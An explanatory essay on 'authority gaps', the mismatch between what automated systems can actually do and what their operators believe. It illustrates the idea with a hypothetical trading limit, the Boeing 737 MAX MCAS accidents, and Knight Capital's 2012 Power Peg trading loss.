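# Gaps between the configured authority of automated systems and operators' understanding of it

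## What a system can do and what its operators believe it can do

An automated system acts without a person approving each step. An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls and a trading program sends orders to an exchange, both within limits that somebody fixed in advance through code, settings and permissions. Operators seldom have these limits in front of them, so they rely on what they believe the system can do. That belief can be wrong even when every component works as its makers intended.

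In a hypothetical case, a firm runs a program that buys and sells shares, and its settings include the line "maximum size: 1,000". The program rejects any single order larger than that. The supervisor responsible for the program has read the line but thinks it limits the daily total. On an ordinary day the program trades only a few hundred shares, so she sees no sign of her mistake.

The program's *configured authority* is what its code, settings, permissions and limits allow it to do without further human approval. In this case, it can send any order of up to 1,000 shares. Its *effective authority* is what it can bring about in practice, counting repeated actions, connected systems and limits that fail. If it can send 500 orders a day, it can order 500,000 shares a day, worth $10 million at $20 a share. The supervisor's *understood authority* is what she believes the program can and will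 do by itself, which is to order 1,000 shares a day, worth $20,000. An *authority gap* is any difference between effective and understood authority for a given operator at a given time. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises, maintains or is accountable for the system.

### The gap as two sets

Let E be the set of everything the system can bring about, and U the set of everything a given operator believes it can and will do by itself. (The notation is a device of this text.) The sets can differ in two directions:

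- E minus U is *unrecognised authority*: things the system can do that the operator does not know it can do.
- U minus E holds each *assumed function*: something the operator believes the system will do, such as braking, that nobody has set it up to do.

In the example, E contains every daily total from 1 to 500,000 shares and U contains only the totals up to 1,000. The other 499,000 totals, from 1,001 upwards, are unrecognised authority. The same misreading also puts into U an automatic stop that E lacks, because the supervisor believes the program will halt at the thousandth share of the day. This second error makes the first harder to notice, since a person who believes in an automatic stop has little reason to watch the running total.

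The number of actions that operators don't know a system can take is a poor guide to the danger, because a single one may be fatal even if thousands of others are harmless.

Finding out what belongs in E is harder than reading the settings, and an older distinction from computer security explains why. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro separate permission, which covers what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, though an audit of his permissions alone would not show it.

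Bob's authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behavior. One can compute a cautious upper bound from the permissions alone by assuming that every program passes on whatever it can, then tighten it using knowledge of what particular programs actually do. The 500,000 shares are a bound of this sort. Nobody expects the program to trade that much, but nothing in it would prevent that. Effective authority is slightly broader than the notion of authority in *Paradigm Regained*, which counts only effects that programs reach within the rules of the system, because it also includes what happens when a limit breaks.

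### Whose belief, and when

A system has one E, but each operator has their own U, so there can be as many gaps as there are operators, and the question of whether "the firm" understood its program has no single answer. The maintainer who wrote the size check knows that it runs once per order, so she has no gap on this point. A trader who once watched the program handle 40,000 shares on a busy day knows that the limit does not apply to the daily total, but he may think 40,000 is the maximum. Their manager knows only what the supervisor has said. The regulator has a document in which the firm truthfully states that it limits order size.

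Changes over time matter as much. Suppose a maintainer raises the number of orders from 500 to 5,000 a day to handle a busier market. E now reaches five million shares, but the line in the settings still reads 1,000 and nobody's belief has changed. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* cites Tesla's software updates as a case where training cannot keep up with changes in design. U also changes when the one person who knew leaves, or when everyone else learns from a near miss.

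A *mode* is a state of the system that determines what effect an input or event has. For example, a trading program writes orders to a log in test mode and sends them to the exchange in live mode. A *dormant function* is code or a permission that is no longer used but can still be activated, like the old trading code at the broker Knight Capital in 2012. *Change management* covers the procedures for proposing, reviewing, testing, installing and recording changes to a system.

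A *hard limit* is one that the system enforces itself, without relying on a person to notice anything. An e-mail to the supervisor at 1,000 shares would not be a hard limit, because someone would have to notice it. The per-order check is a hard limit and works perfectly, but it bounds a different quantity from the one she has in mind.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* adds that it should hold them only for as long as it needs them. Miller and Shapiro point out that the rule could mean least permission or least authority, and they use two Unix commands that copy one file into another to show how much such details matter. With `cp`, the user passes two file names as text, so the program must be able to open any file the user could have named, which means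 all of the user's files. With `cat` and two redirection signs, the user's command shell opens the two files first and hands over only those. In practice `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, although it does not need them. The user sees the same result from both commands, so watching a system do its job reveals little about what else it could do.

### Problems that resemble the gap

An authority gap is a mismatch between a machine and somebody's belief about it. It differs from a malfunction, in which the machine departs from its specification, and either can occur without the other. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. An article in Communications of the ACM describes cars that speed up as their drivers leave a motorway, because the vehicle ahead has gone. The function is working, but a driver who did not expect the acceleration had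 not recognised the system's authority to speed up. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, collects similar aviation events, in which the automation "performs as designed" and the crew's understanding of it is incomplete or wrong.

Malfunction and unrecognised authority are hard to separate when they occur together. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a fatal accident to a Turkish Airlines flight. The autothrottle's flare mode, which is meant to reduce engine power in the last moments before touchdown, activated incorrectly and reduced power while the autopilot was still flying the aircraft. The activation was a malfunction, but the autothrottle then did what it was designed to do in that mode. If the pilots did not know that a false activation could reduce power while the rest of the automation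 carried on, the accident also involved unrecognised authority, because effective authority includes what a system can do when part of it fails. The accident probably belongs in both categories, so an investigator would have to ask why the mode activated and, separately, what the crew believed could happen.

Over-trust is a mistake about how well a system performs. A supervisor who knows that the limit applies per order, but greatly overestimates how often the program picks good trades, has misjudged its reliability and has no authority gap. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow an automated cue without checking readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they have the evidence and follow the cue anyway. Neither form requires a false belief about what the system can do. Over-trust is harder to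 separate from reliance on an assumed function. A driver who expects her car to brake for a stationary lorry is over-trusting it if it does so nine times in ten, but is relying on an assumed function if its makers never gave it that ability.

According to the same article in Communications of the ACM, pilots and train operators counter the loss of manual skill by practicing with the automation switched off. This addresses what the person can do, but a pilot with excellent manual skills can still be wrong about what her autopilot will do next.

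Intrusion by an outsider is the last related problem, and it is closely connected to this gap. Miller and Shapiro observe that a game of Solitaire needs little more than its own window and perhaps one file for saved games, but on ordinary operating systems it runs with all of the user's authority. It could search the user's e-mail and sell what it finds without breaking any rule of the system. They add that the flaws attackers exploit this way are not bugs in the usual sense, since each operating system is functioning as specified. An intruder who takes over the game uses authority the game already had and the user very likely never knew about, so the gap exists whether or not anyone breaks in.

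### How researchers classify such events

Human-factors researchers have argued over whether to call events like these "automation failures". Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making in 2023, and commentaries followed in 2024. In Cooke's summary, they want a definition that covers more than failures of the automation itself but not every human misconception about automation. Their taxonomy divides automation-induced trouble into three classes. Elementary failures are isolated breakdowns of components. Systemic failures arise in the interplay of equipment, logic and functions, for instance when automation works as designed on bad data from a failed part elsewhere. The third class is breakdowns in human-automation interaction. Skraaning and Jamieson don't count human and organisational slips and misconceptions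 as automation-induced, and put them in a separate category.

That exclusion matters here because an authority gap is by definition a misconception. Cooke objects to the exclusion, arguing that a poor mental model may come from the design of the automation (she mentions Tesla's use of the name "auto pilot") or from training that does not match the machine, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. Her objection looks right for the order program. The supervisor's error came from a line in the settings that omitted the words "per order". If the firm classifies the event as a human misconception, the line will stay as it is, and her successor could make the same error.

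In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) questions the practice of sorting failures into categories. A failure is an unmet expectation, and it is unclear who sets and who judges that expectation, whether the organisation's own evaluators, the courts or society at large. The categories also overlap. The taxonomy lists operators' ignorance of their automation due to inadequate training under misconceptions, yet a poor interface may have kept those operators from learning on the job. Labels also affect who is blamed. "Automation failure" directs investigators to development and testing, and "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator's training, but neither phrase does much to hold organisations or oversight agencies to account. Chiou would keep the taxonomy for testing systems and allow its labels to overlap. Defining the gap for one operator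 at a time avoids part of the difficulty she raises, because it states whose expectation is at issue, but it does not settle who ought to have known.

Van Paassen and colleagues sort by mechanism, and their four classes show where a gap can enter.

| Class | What happens | Example | Place of an authority gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator, power supply or calculation fails | Qantas flight 72, where wrongly labelled data slipped past validation | None needed |
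| Design-induced | The automation works as programmed but defeats its users' or designers' goals | A cockpit door that opened by design when cabin pressure failed, and blocked a lavatory door | Present if the crew did not know the door would open |
| Coordination | People and automation use different information, or the automation acts too fast or too obscurely to follow | Confusion about autopilot modes | Usually central |
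| Systemic | Several automated functions compete for attention or interfere with each other | The Turkish Airlines accident | Likely, since each function may be familiar and the combination not |

Their account also explains why a machine will carry on with an action that any informed person would stop. They argue that current automation works by skill, meaning continuous control, and by rule, meaning that it checks conditions, starts a task and executes it. It has no level at which it compares the result with the overall purpose. An order program built this way will send its four-hundredth identical order just as it sent the first. A person has to notice that something is odd, and can only do so with a roughly correct U.

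Understanding a system correctly is not always enough to control it. Van Paassen and colleagues ask whether operators can really control the outcome, and they cite cars that brake for obstacles that are not there. The driver has no quick way to override the car, so knowing about the fault helps her little. In other cases, operators may not need a complete understanding. Airline pilots leave engine protection to a digital controller that is so reliable, and works in such a well-defined domain, that manual control could not improve on it. Gaps between a system's authority and operators' understanding of it do the most damage where stakes are high and the surroundings are hard to specify in advance.

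Mumaw would address the problem through the interface, which he says should show the automation's state, its current targets, its limitations in reaching them, whether it is nearing an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances, and how to intervene. For the order program, a display reading "1,000 per order, 500,000 possible today" would have closed most of the gap between what the program could do and what its operators believed it could do.

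### Kinds of evidence

Showing that a gap existed requires evidence of both what the system could do (E) and what somebody believed it could do (U) at the same moment, and few kinds of evidence establish both well. Accident investigations reconstruct the machine in detail, but they start from cases that ended in harm and infer beliefs afterwards. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, called for less subjective explanations of accidents that go beyond assigning blame. Enforcement records set out what a regulator needed to establish a breach, which may leave out what individual employees thought. Formal models can prove that a mismatch is possible, but not that any real operator holds the mistaken belief. In simulator experiments, researchers can control the machine and test what operators believe, but usually with few participants and in short sessions. Surveys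 reach many more people, but they record what people say they believe when they are not operating the system. Field studies of software count settings and permissions on a large scale but seldom record what anyone thought those settings did. Incident reports on AI agents are the most recent and least uniform evidence, and they often come from a company or user with an interest in how the incident is described.

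## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a faulty sensor led flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

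Much of the public record comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The dated e-mails and test results it cites deserve more weight than its critical language. It also reports findings from other inquiries, including those by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, and the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation.

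### What MCAS moved and why Boeing added it

In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus, Boeing chose to put new engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low on the ground, so the larger engines had to be mounted higher and further forward on the wing. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. During a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, which did not meet the requirement for a smooth response. Small metal vanes on the wings did not fix the problem, so Boeing turned to software.

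MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged flap on the stabiliser's rear edge moved by the control column. They can also trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser with electric switches, so that they do not have to hold a constant force on the column. An older function, Speed Trim, already trimmed the aircraft automatically in some conditions. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

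According to the JATR, MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, moving it to change how the column felt rather than to trim the aircraft. The panel believed that a dedicated FAA review would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. A pilot pulling back on the column as hard as possible might therefore be unable to counteract the stabiliser.

### A limit on each activation

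As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, a combination that airline passengers should never experience. Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

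The 2.5-degree limit applied to a single activation. According to a bulletin that Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash, the system could trim the nose down for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their trim switches, but the system could start again five seconds after they released the switches, and it would keep doing so until someone disconnected the electric trim.

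Let d be the movement in one activation, r the amount that the crew trims back afterwards, and n the number of activations. If d and r stay the same each time, the stabiliser ends up displaced by

n × (d − r)

in the nose-down direction, unless it reaches its mechanical stop first. A limit on d therefore limits the total only if something also limits n, or if the crew takes out everything MCAS puts in. Suppose that a crew recovers 2 degrees out of every 2.5. It loses half a degree per cycle and is 5 degrees out after ten cycles. Two full activations with no correction produce the same 5 degrees, and Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air 610 and four times on Ethiopian 302. Like the per-order limit in the share-trading example, the number was correct and bounded the wrong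 quantity.

Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. Under the formula, that judgment is right when r equals d every time. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told Congress in 2019 that the dive followed when MCAS "wasn't trimmed out, as we assumed it would be".

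In June 2016 a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but conceded that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is broadly what happened to Lion Air 610. In the same week another engineer assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if its sensor data were faulty. It did not do so in either crash, so automatic shutdown was an *assumed function* even within the manufacturer.

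Boeing had already built an MCAS with tighter limits for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767. This MCAS could move the stabiliser only once per activation, had less power to lower the nose, and took data from at least two angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the column. The MAX also carries two such sensors, but its MCAS read only one per flight, alternating between them. An engineer asked in December 2015 whether this left the system vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

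Because the system had no *hard limit* on repeated activation, safety depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would recognise an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the trim motor keeps running, and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot did so, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who reported the session asked his colleagues whether pilots trained on the system would respond quickly enough, or whether they should assume that some would not. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone gave it to the FAA.

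One slow reaction, recorded before the redesign, is weak evidence about pilots in general. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, drew better evidence from the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before the first crash, on which MCAS also activated but the crew landed safely. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column and warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

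### Who knew about the redesign

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a computer-based course, without simulator training. In the spring of 2013, a group of employees discussed how MCAS might affect that goal. According to their minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally and to describe the system externally as an addition to Speed Trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf accepted the plan.

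Boeing had also considered a cockpit light to show when MCAS had failed, which would have revealed to pilots that the system existed. It dropped the idea and used the existing Speed Trim light instead.

On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders met at eight in the morning and approved the redesign. At 11:16 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, wrote to an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need. He asked for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the original design much better than the one his superiors had approved that morning. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not interview Forkner or establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote.

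The table shows how unevenly knowledge of MCAS was spread before the first crash.

| Operator | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers working on MCAS | The redesign, repeated activation and the ten-second result | That faulty sensor data would not shut MCAS down, in at least one case |
| Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign | That MCAS would now act at lower speeds | That it used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and the ten-second result |
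| FAA staff on certification test flights | The redesigned MCAS in operation, according to Boeing | The ten-second result |
| FAA certification engineers | MCAS by name, as a change to Speed Trim for limited conditions | Key details of its structure, inputs and limits |
| FAA training evaluators | MCAS by name, and Forkner's assurance | The redesign |
| Southwest Airlines | The original design, from two slides in a 2014 presentation | The ten-second result |
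| Most airline pilots | Nothing | That MCAS existed |

Teal's row is the most surprising because he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design and certification, yet he could evidently approve a change in a system's authority without understanding that authority. The engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities, not to him.

The *change management* process that should have informed the FAA of MCAS's expansion to low speeds also failed. When asked who was responsible for telling the regulator, Teal said that the certification plans would have to be updated. The JATR found that neither these plans nor a preliminary safety assessment described the expansion. The FAA could have examined MCAS itself, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially retained two safety analyses that covered MCAS, then delegated their approval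 to Boeing in the last months before certification. FAA staff and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on features of the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. According to the Inspector General, the FAA carried out its first detailed analysis of the system in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

### An alert that could not appear

Pilots also believed the MAX had an alert that did not work on most of the aircraft. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to appear on the flight display if the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This alert had been standard on the 737 since 2006, but more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft could not display it.

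A software repair introduced the fault. In November 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert should work whether or not the airline had bought an optional dial showing the angle of attack. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear when one sensor was supplying no valid data, which made the alert meaningless. Collins fixed this by having the software show the alert only if the dial was on display, so the alert again depended on the optional dial. Boeing retested the problem it had reported, found it fixed and accepted the software.

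Boeing discovered the side effect in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It put off the correction until 2020, kept delivering aircraft and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. A manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still described a working alert. Boeing maintains the missing alert did not reduce safety, and its senior leaders say they learned of the problem only after the first crash.

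The committee lists the missing alert as one of three missed chances to find the faulty sensor before flight 610, since the crew of the previous flight might have seen the message and reported it to maintenance. It is less certain that the alert would have helped pilots already fighting a dive, because it would have given no information about MCAS. But a crew that trusted its manual could take the absence of the alert as a sign that the sensors agreed, so crews were worse off believing the aircraft had the alert than knowing it did not.

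### What belongs in a pilot's manual

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the removal of MCAS from the manual. He told Congress that Boeing intended the manual to give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, not to teach them the details of its systems. Limiting a manual to what is useful to pilots is reasonable, because a crew under pressure has to find the right page, and pilots already rely on digital engine controllers without needing to understand how they work. Boeing also believed that the procedure for a runaway stabiliser would deal with an unwanted MCAS activation. If so, pilots had no practical use for the software's name.

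The Lion Air investigators replied that pilots have to recognise a fault before they can choose a procedure. A crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, said that the signs of an MCAS failure differ significantly from those of a runaway stabiliser, which slows diagnosis.

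The investigators have the better argument. Boeing's principle works when a hidden function fails in a way that looks like something the crew already knows, and the three MCAS flights showed that MCAS did not fail that way. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the manual short. A May 2013 entry in its database described every new term as a cost to the company and the airlines, because manuals and training would have to change. Usefulness and cost both favoured a short manual, so Boeing had little reason to check whether MCAS fitted the principle. In October 2019 Hamilton accepted that pilots want more information and said that Boeing would put it in the manuals.

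### Between the two crashes

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines the bulletin that described the trim cycle. It listed the warnings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor might cause and directed crews to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but did not mention MCAS. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive with nearly the same list, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. The agency later explained that using a system name that did not appear in the pilots' documents might have confused them in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than investigating MCAS.

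Airlines wanted to know more, and on 10 November 2018 Boeing sent them a message that named MCAS. Boeing explained what activated the system, how far and how fast it moved the stabiliser, and that it could activate repeatedly. In January 2019 Boeing proposed the lowest level of pilot training on MCAS, in which pilots read written material and nobody checks whether they have absorbed it.

Ethiopian 302 crashed four months after the November message. By then Boeing had told every airline flying the MAX what the system could do, so a lack of published information cannot fully explain the second crash. The pilots may not have absorbed the information, or they may have understood it but been unable to act on it in time as several alarms sounded and the control column became harder to pull back. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, after other civil aviation authorities had done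 so.

The eventual correction built the limits into the software. The committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing was changing MCAS to use both sensors. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again that November, shortly before Congress amended the certification law. The approved software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column alone. In the terms used above, n is now one per event and d is small enough to leave the pilots in control. These limits apply even if the crew has never heard of MCAS, and they closely resemble those of the tanker.

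### Concealment and fragmented communication

Many people outside Boeing knew little about MCAS, but the company says it hid nothing. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, Boeing wrote that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. It also wrote that it had told regulators many times about the system's wider operating range.

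The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and sometimes described it as new. The JATR concluded that this information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups, which made the system's implications hard to recognise. Teal's ignorance also suggests fragmentation, since Boeing had no motive to deceive its own chief project engineer. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office drafted a review of MCAS's certification that found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the regulations. If the draft was right, a manufacturer could comply with the rules and still leave its regulator with a badly incomplete understanding of a system.

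Concealment requires knowing that a fact matters and keeping it from someone who needs it. The 2013 plan comes close to this, because avoiding extra scrutiny and training was one of its stated aims. Yet describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim was technically accurate, and the plan did not call for hiding the system from the FAA. The committee found it difficult to tell intentional deception from poor judgement in the handling of the manual and the test data.

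In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admits that its employees deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. Boeing obtained a decision on pilot training based on incomplete and inaccurate information, and it accepts that this conduct broke the law. "Concealment" is therefore the right word for its dealings with the FAA's training evaluators. The admission does not cover its dealings with the FAA's certification engineers, where the public evidence better fits fragmentation of information, though the decision to play down MCAS must have made that information harder to piece together.

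No court ever tried Boeing on these facts. According to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors charged the company in January 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution while it met certain conditions. In May 2024 they determined that Boeing had breached those conditions by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing and prosecutors then negotiated a guilty plea, which the judge rejected that December. The non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 set a total penalty of $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid, and a further $444.5 million for the families of the dead.

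The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Some of the families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, and a panel refused in March 2026. It held, among other things, that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect on 18 June 2026, ending the case without a conviction, although Boeing had made a detailed admission.

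Prosecutors also charged Forkner personally, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The acquittal is compatible with Boeing's admission, because the jury had to decide whether his guilt was proved beyond reasonable doubt, while Boeing settled and accepted responsibility for its employees' acts. Neither the acquittal nor the settlement establishes what Forkner knew at 11:16 on the morning of the redesign.

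### What an accident inquiry can prove

Investigators can reconstruct a machine's *effective authority* with great confidence. Flight recorders preserve each movement of the stabiliser, design documents give the limits, and a simulator can repeat the sequence. The claim that MCAS could act repeatedly on data from one faulty sensor is about as secure as any in this field.

Beliefs are harder to establish. The case for *unrecognised authority* is strong for Lion Air 610 because neither the manual nor the training material mentioned MCAS, so the pilots had no opportunity to learn about it. But investigators have to infer what the crew thought was moving the stabiliser from what the pilots did and said, whereas researchers running a simulator experiment on mode awareness can stop and ask. Questioning living witnesses does not always settle what they believed either. Teal was asked four questions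 in 2020 about the request to change the manual, and he answered each time that he did not recall.

The inquiries also cannot establish how the flights would have ended if the pilots had known about MCAS. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight survived the same fault even though their manual did not describe MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew died after Boeing had sent Ethiopian Airlines a description. Three flights are too few to separate the effect of knowledge from those of speed, altitude, workload and luck. They do show that an authority gap can exist without causing a crash, and that publishing a description of a dangerous system is not enough to make it safe.

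Investigators found MCAS because it contributed to two crashes within five months. Crash investigations cannot show how many other automatic functions pilots have never heard of, on the 737 MAX or any other aircraft, because investigators have no reason to look for a function that has never misfired.

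## Enforcement records: automated trading

In 2003 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, stopped using trading software called Power Peg but left the code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 Power Peg ran again for about 45 minutes while Knight was processing 212 small customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

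The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the event in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. To show that Knight had broken a rule on market access, the SEC had to examine the firm's limits, paperwork and internal reviews as well as the faulty code. The order is therefore unusually direct evidence of what a firm thought its controls did.

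### How Power Peg came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customer orders, known as parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill each one. Power Peg, an old function within SMARS, had a counter that added up the shares already traded for a parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled.

Power Peg was dormant after 2003, but a flag, which is a yes-or-no setting on an order, could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter within Power Peg, and Knight did not test Power Peg again. From then on, any order that activated the old code would set off child orders with nothing to stop them.

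The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a scheme for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, so that "yes" would activate the new code once the old code was gone. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of them. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Nobody at Knight realised that the eighth server was, in effect, in a different *mode*.

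The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS processed some orders meant for trading before the market opened at 9:30. By the opening, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Staff who did read them might still have missed the problem, because "disabled" suggests that Power Peg was safely off, and only someone who knew that the code should no longer exist had a reason to worry.

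After the market opened, seven servers processed their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded the parent orders as filled, but that information did not reach SMARS.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming orders activated it there as well. The SEC does not give the team's reasoning, but undoing the latest change is an ordinary response when a new release malfunctions, and it would have helped if the new code had been the cause.

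The people who planned the release knew that Power Peg existed, since they meant to delete it. They did not know that the eighth server still had it, and they apparently did not know that its counter no longer worked. With a working counter, the server would have stopped sending orders once each customer's order was filled, and Knight would probably have had only a minor fault to investigate.

### Executions per order and loss per minute

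SMARS obtained over 4 million executions, meaning completed trades, for the 212 parent orders. The averages are:

- 4,000,000 ÷ 212 ≈ 18,900 executions per customer order
- $460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million lost per minute

The SEC (2013) referred to 4 million orders when it announced the settlement, but it counted executions in its formal order. The average execution was only about 100 shares. As with the repeated activations of MCAS on the 737 MAX, each action was small, and nothing limited how many there could be.

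The loss per minute is a rough guide, because the total loss depended on how prices moved afterwards. Knight was left with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its own trading had also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Even so, the average gives an idea of how much money Knight could have saved by acting on the e-mails. Between the first e-mail and the market opening, it had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost any money.

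### The limits that Knight had

An employee asked on 31 July what would stop a runaway router could have named several controls.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order | Knight had not linked the account to any automatic stop |
| PMON, the main tool for monitoring risk | It displayed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and did not display the limits |
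| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market | It did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| Checks for erroneous orders in the customer interface and order management system | They examined orders before SMARS received them, and nothing compared those with the orders that left it |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They did not count orders that were still outstanding |

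Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. They could recognise a breach only if they already knew the limit, and PMON's figures became inaccurate as the volume rose. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second or so, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to enforce it.

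Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had a *hard limit* that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much. Someone who knew about this limit might have assumed the 33 Account had one too, which would make the stop an *assumed function*, but the SEC does not report that any particular employee thought so.

There is better evidence about the firm's compliance staff, who began assessing the controls in 2011 with the business and technology units. They concluded that the controls satisfied the new market access rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. This kind of check cannot reveal a missing control. The assessment did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

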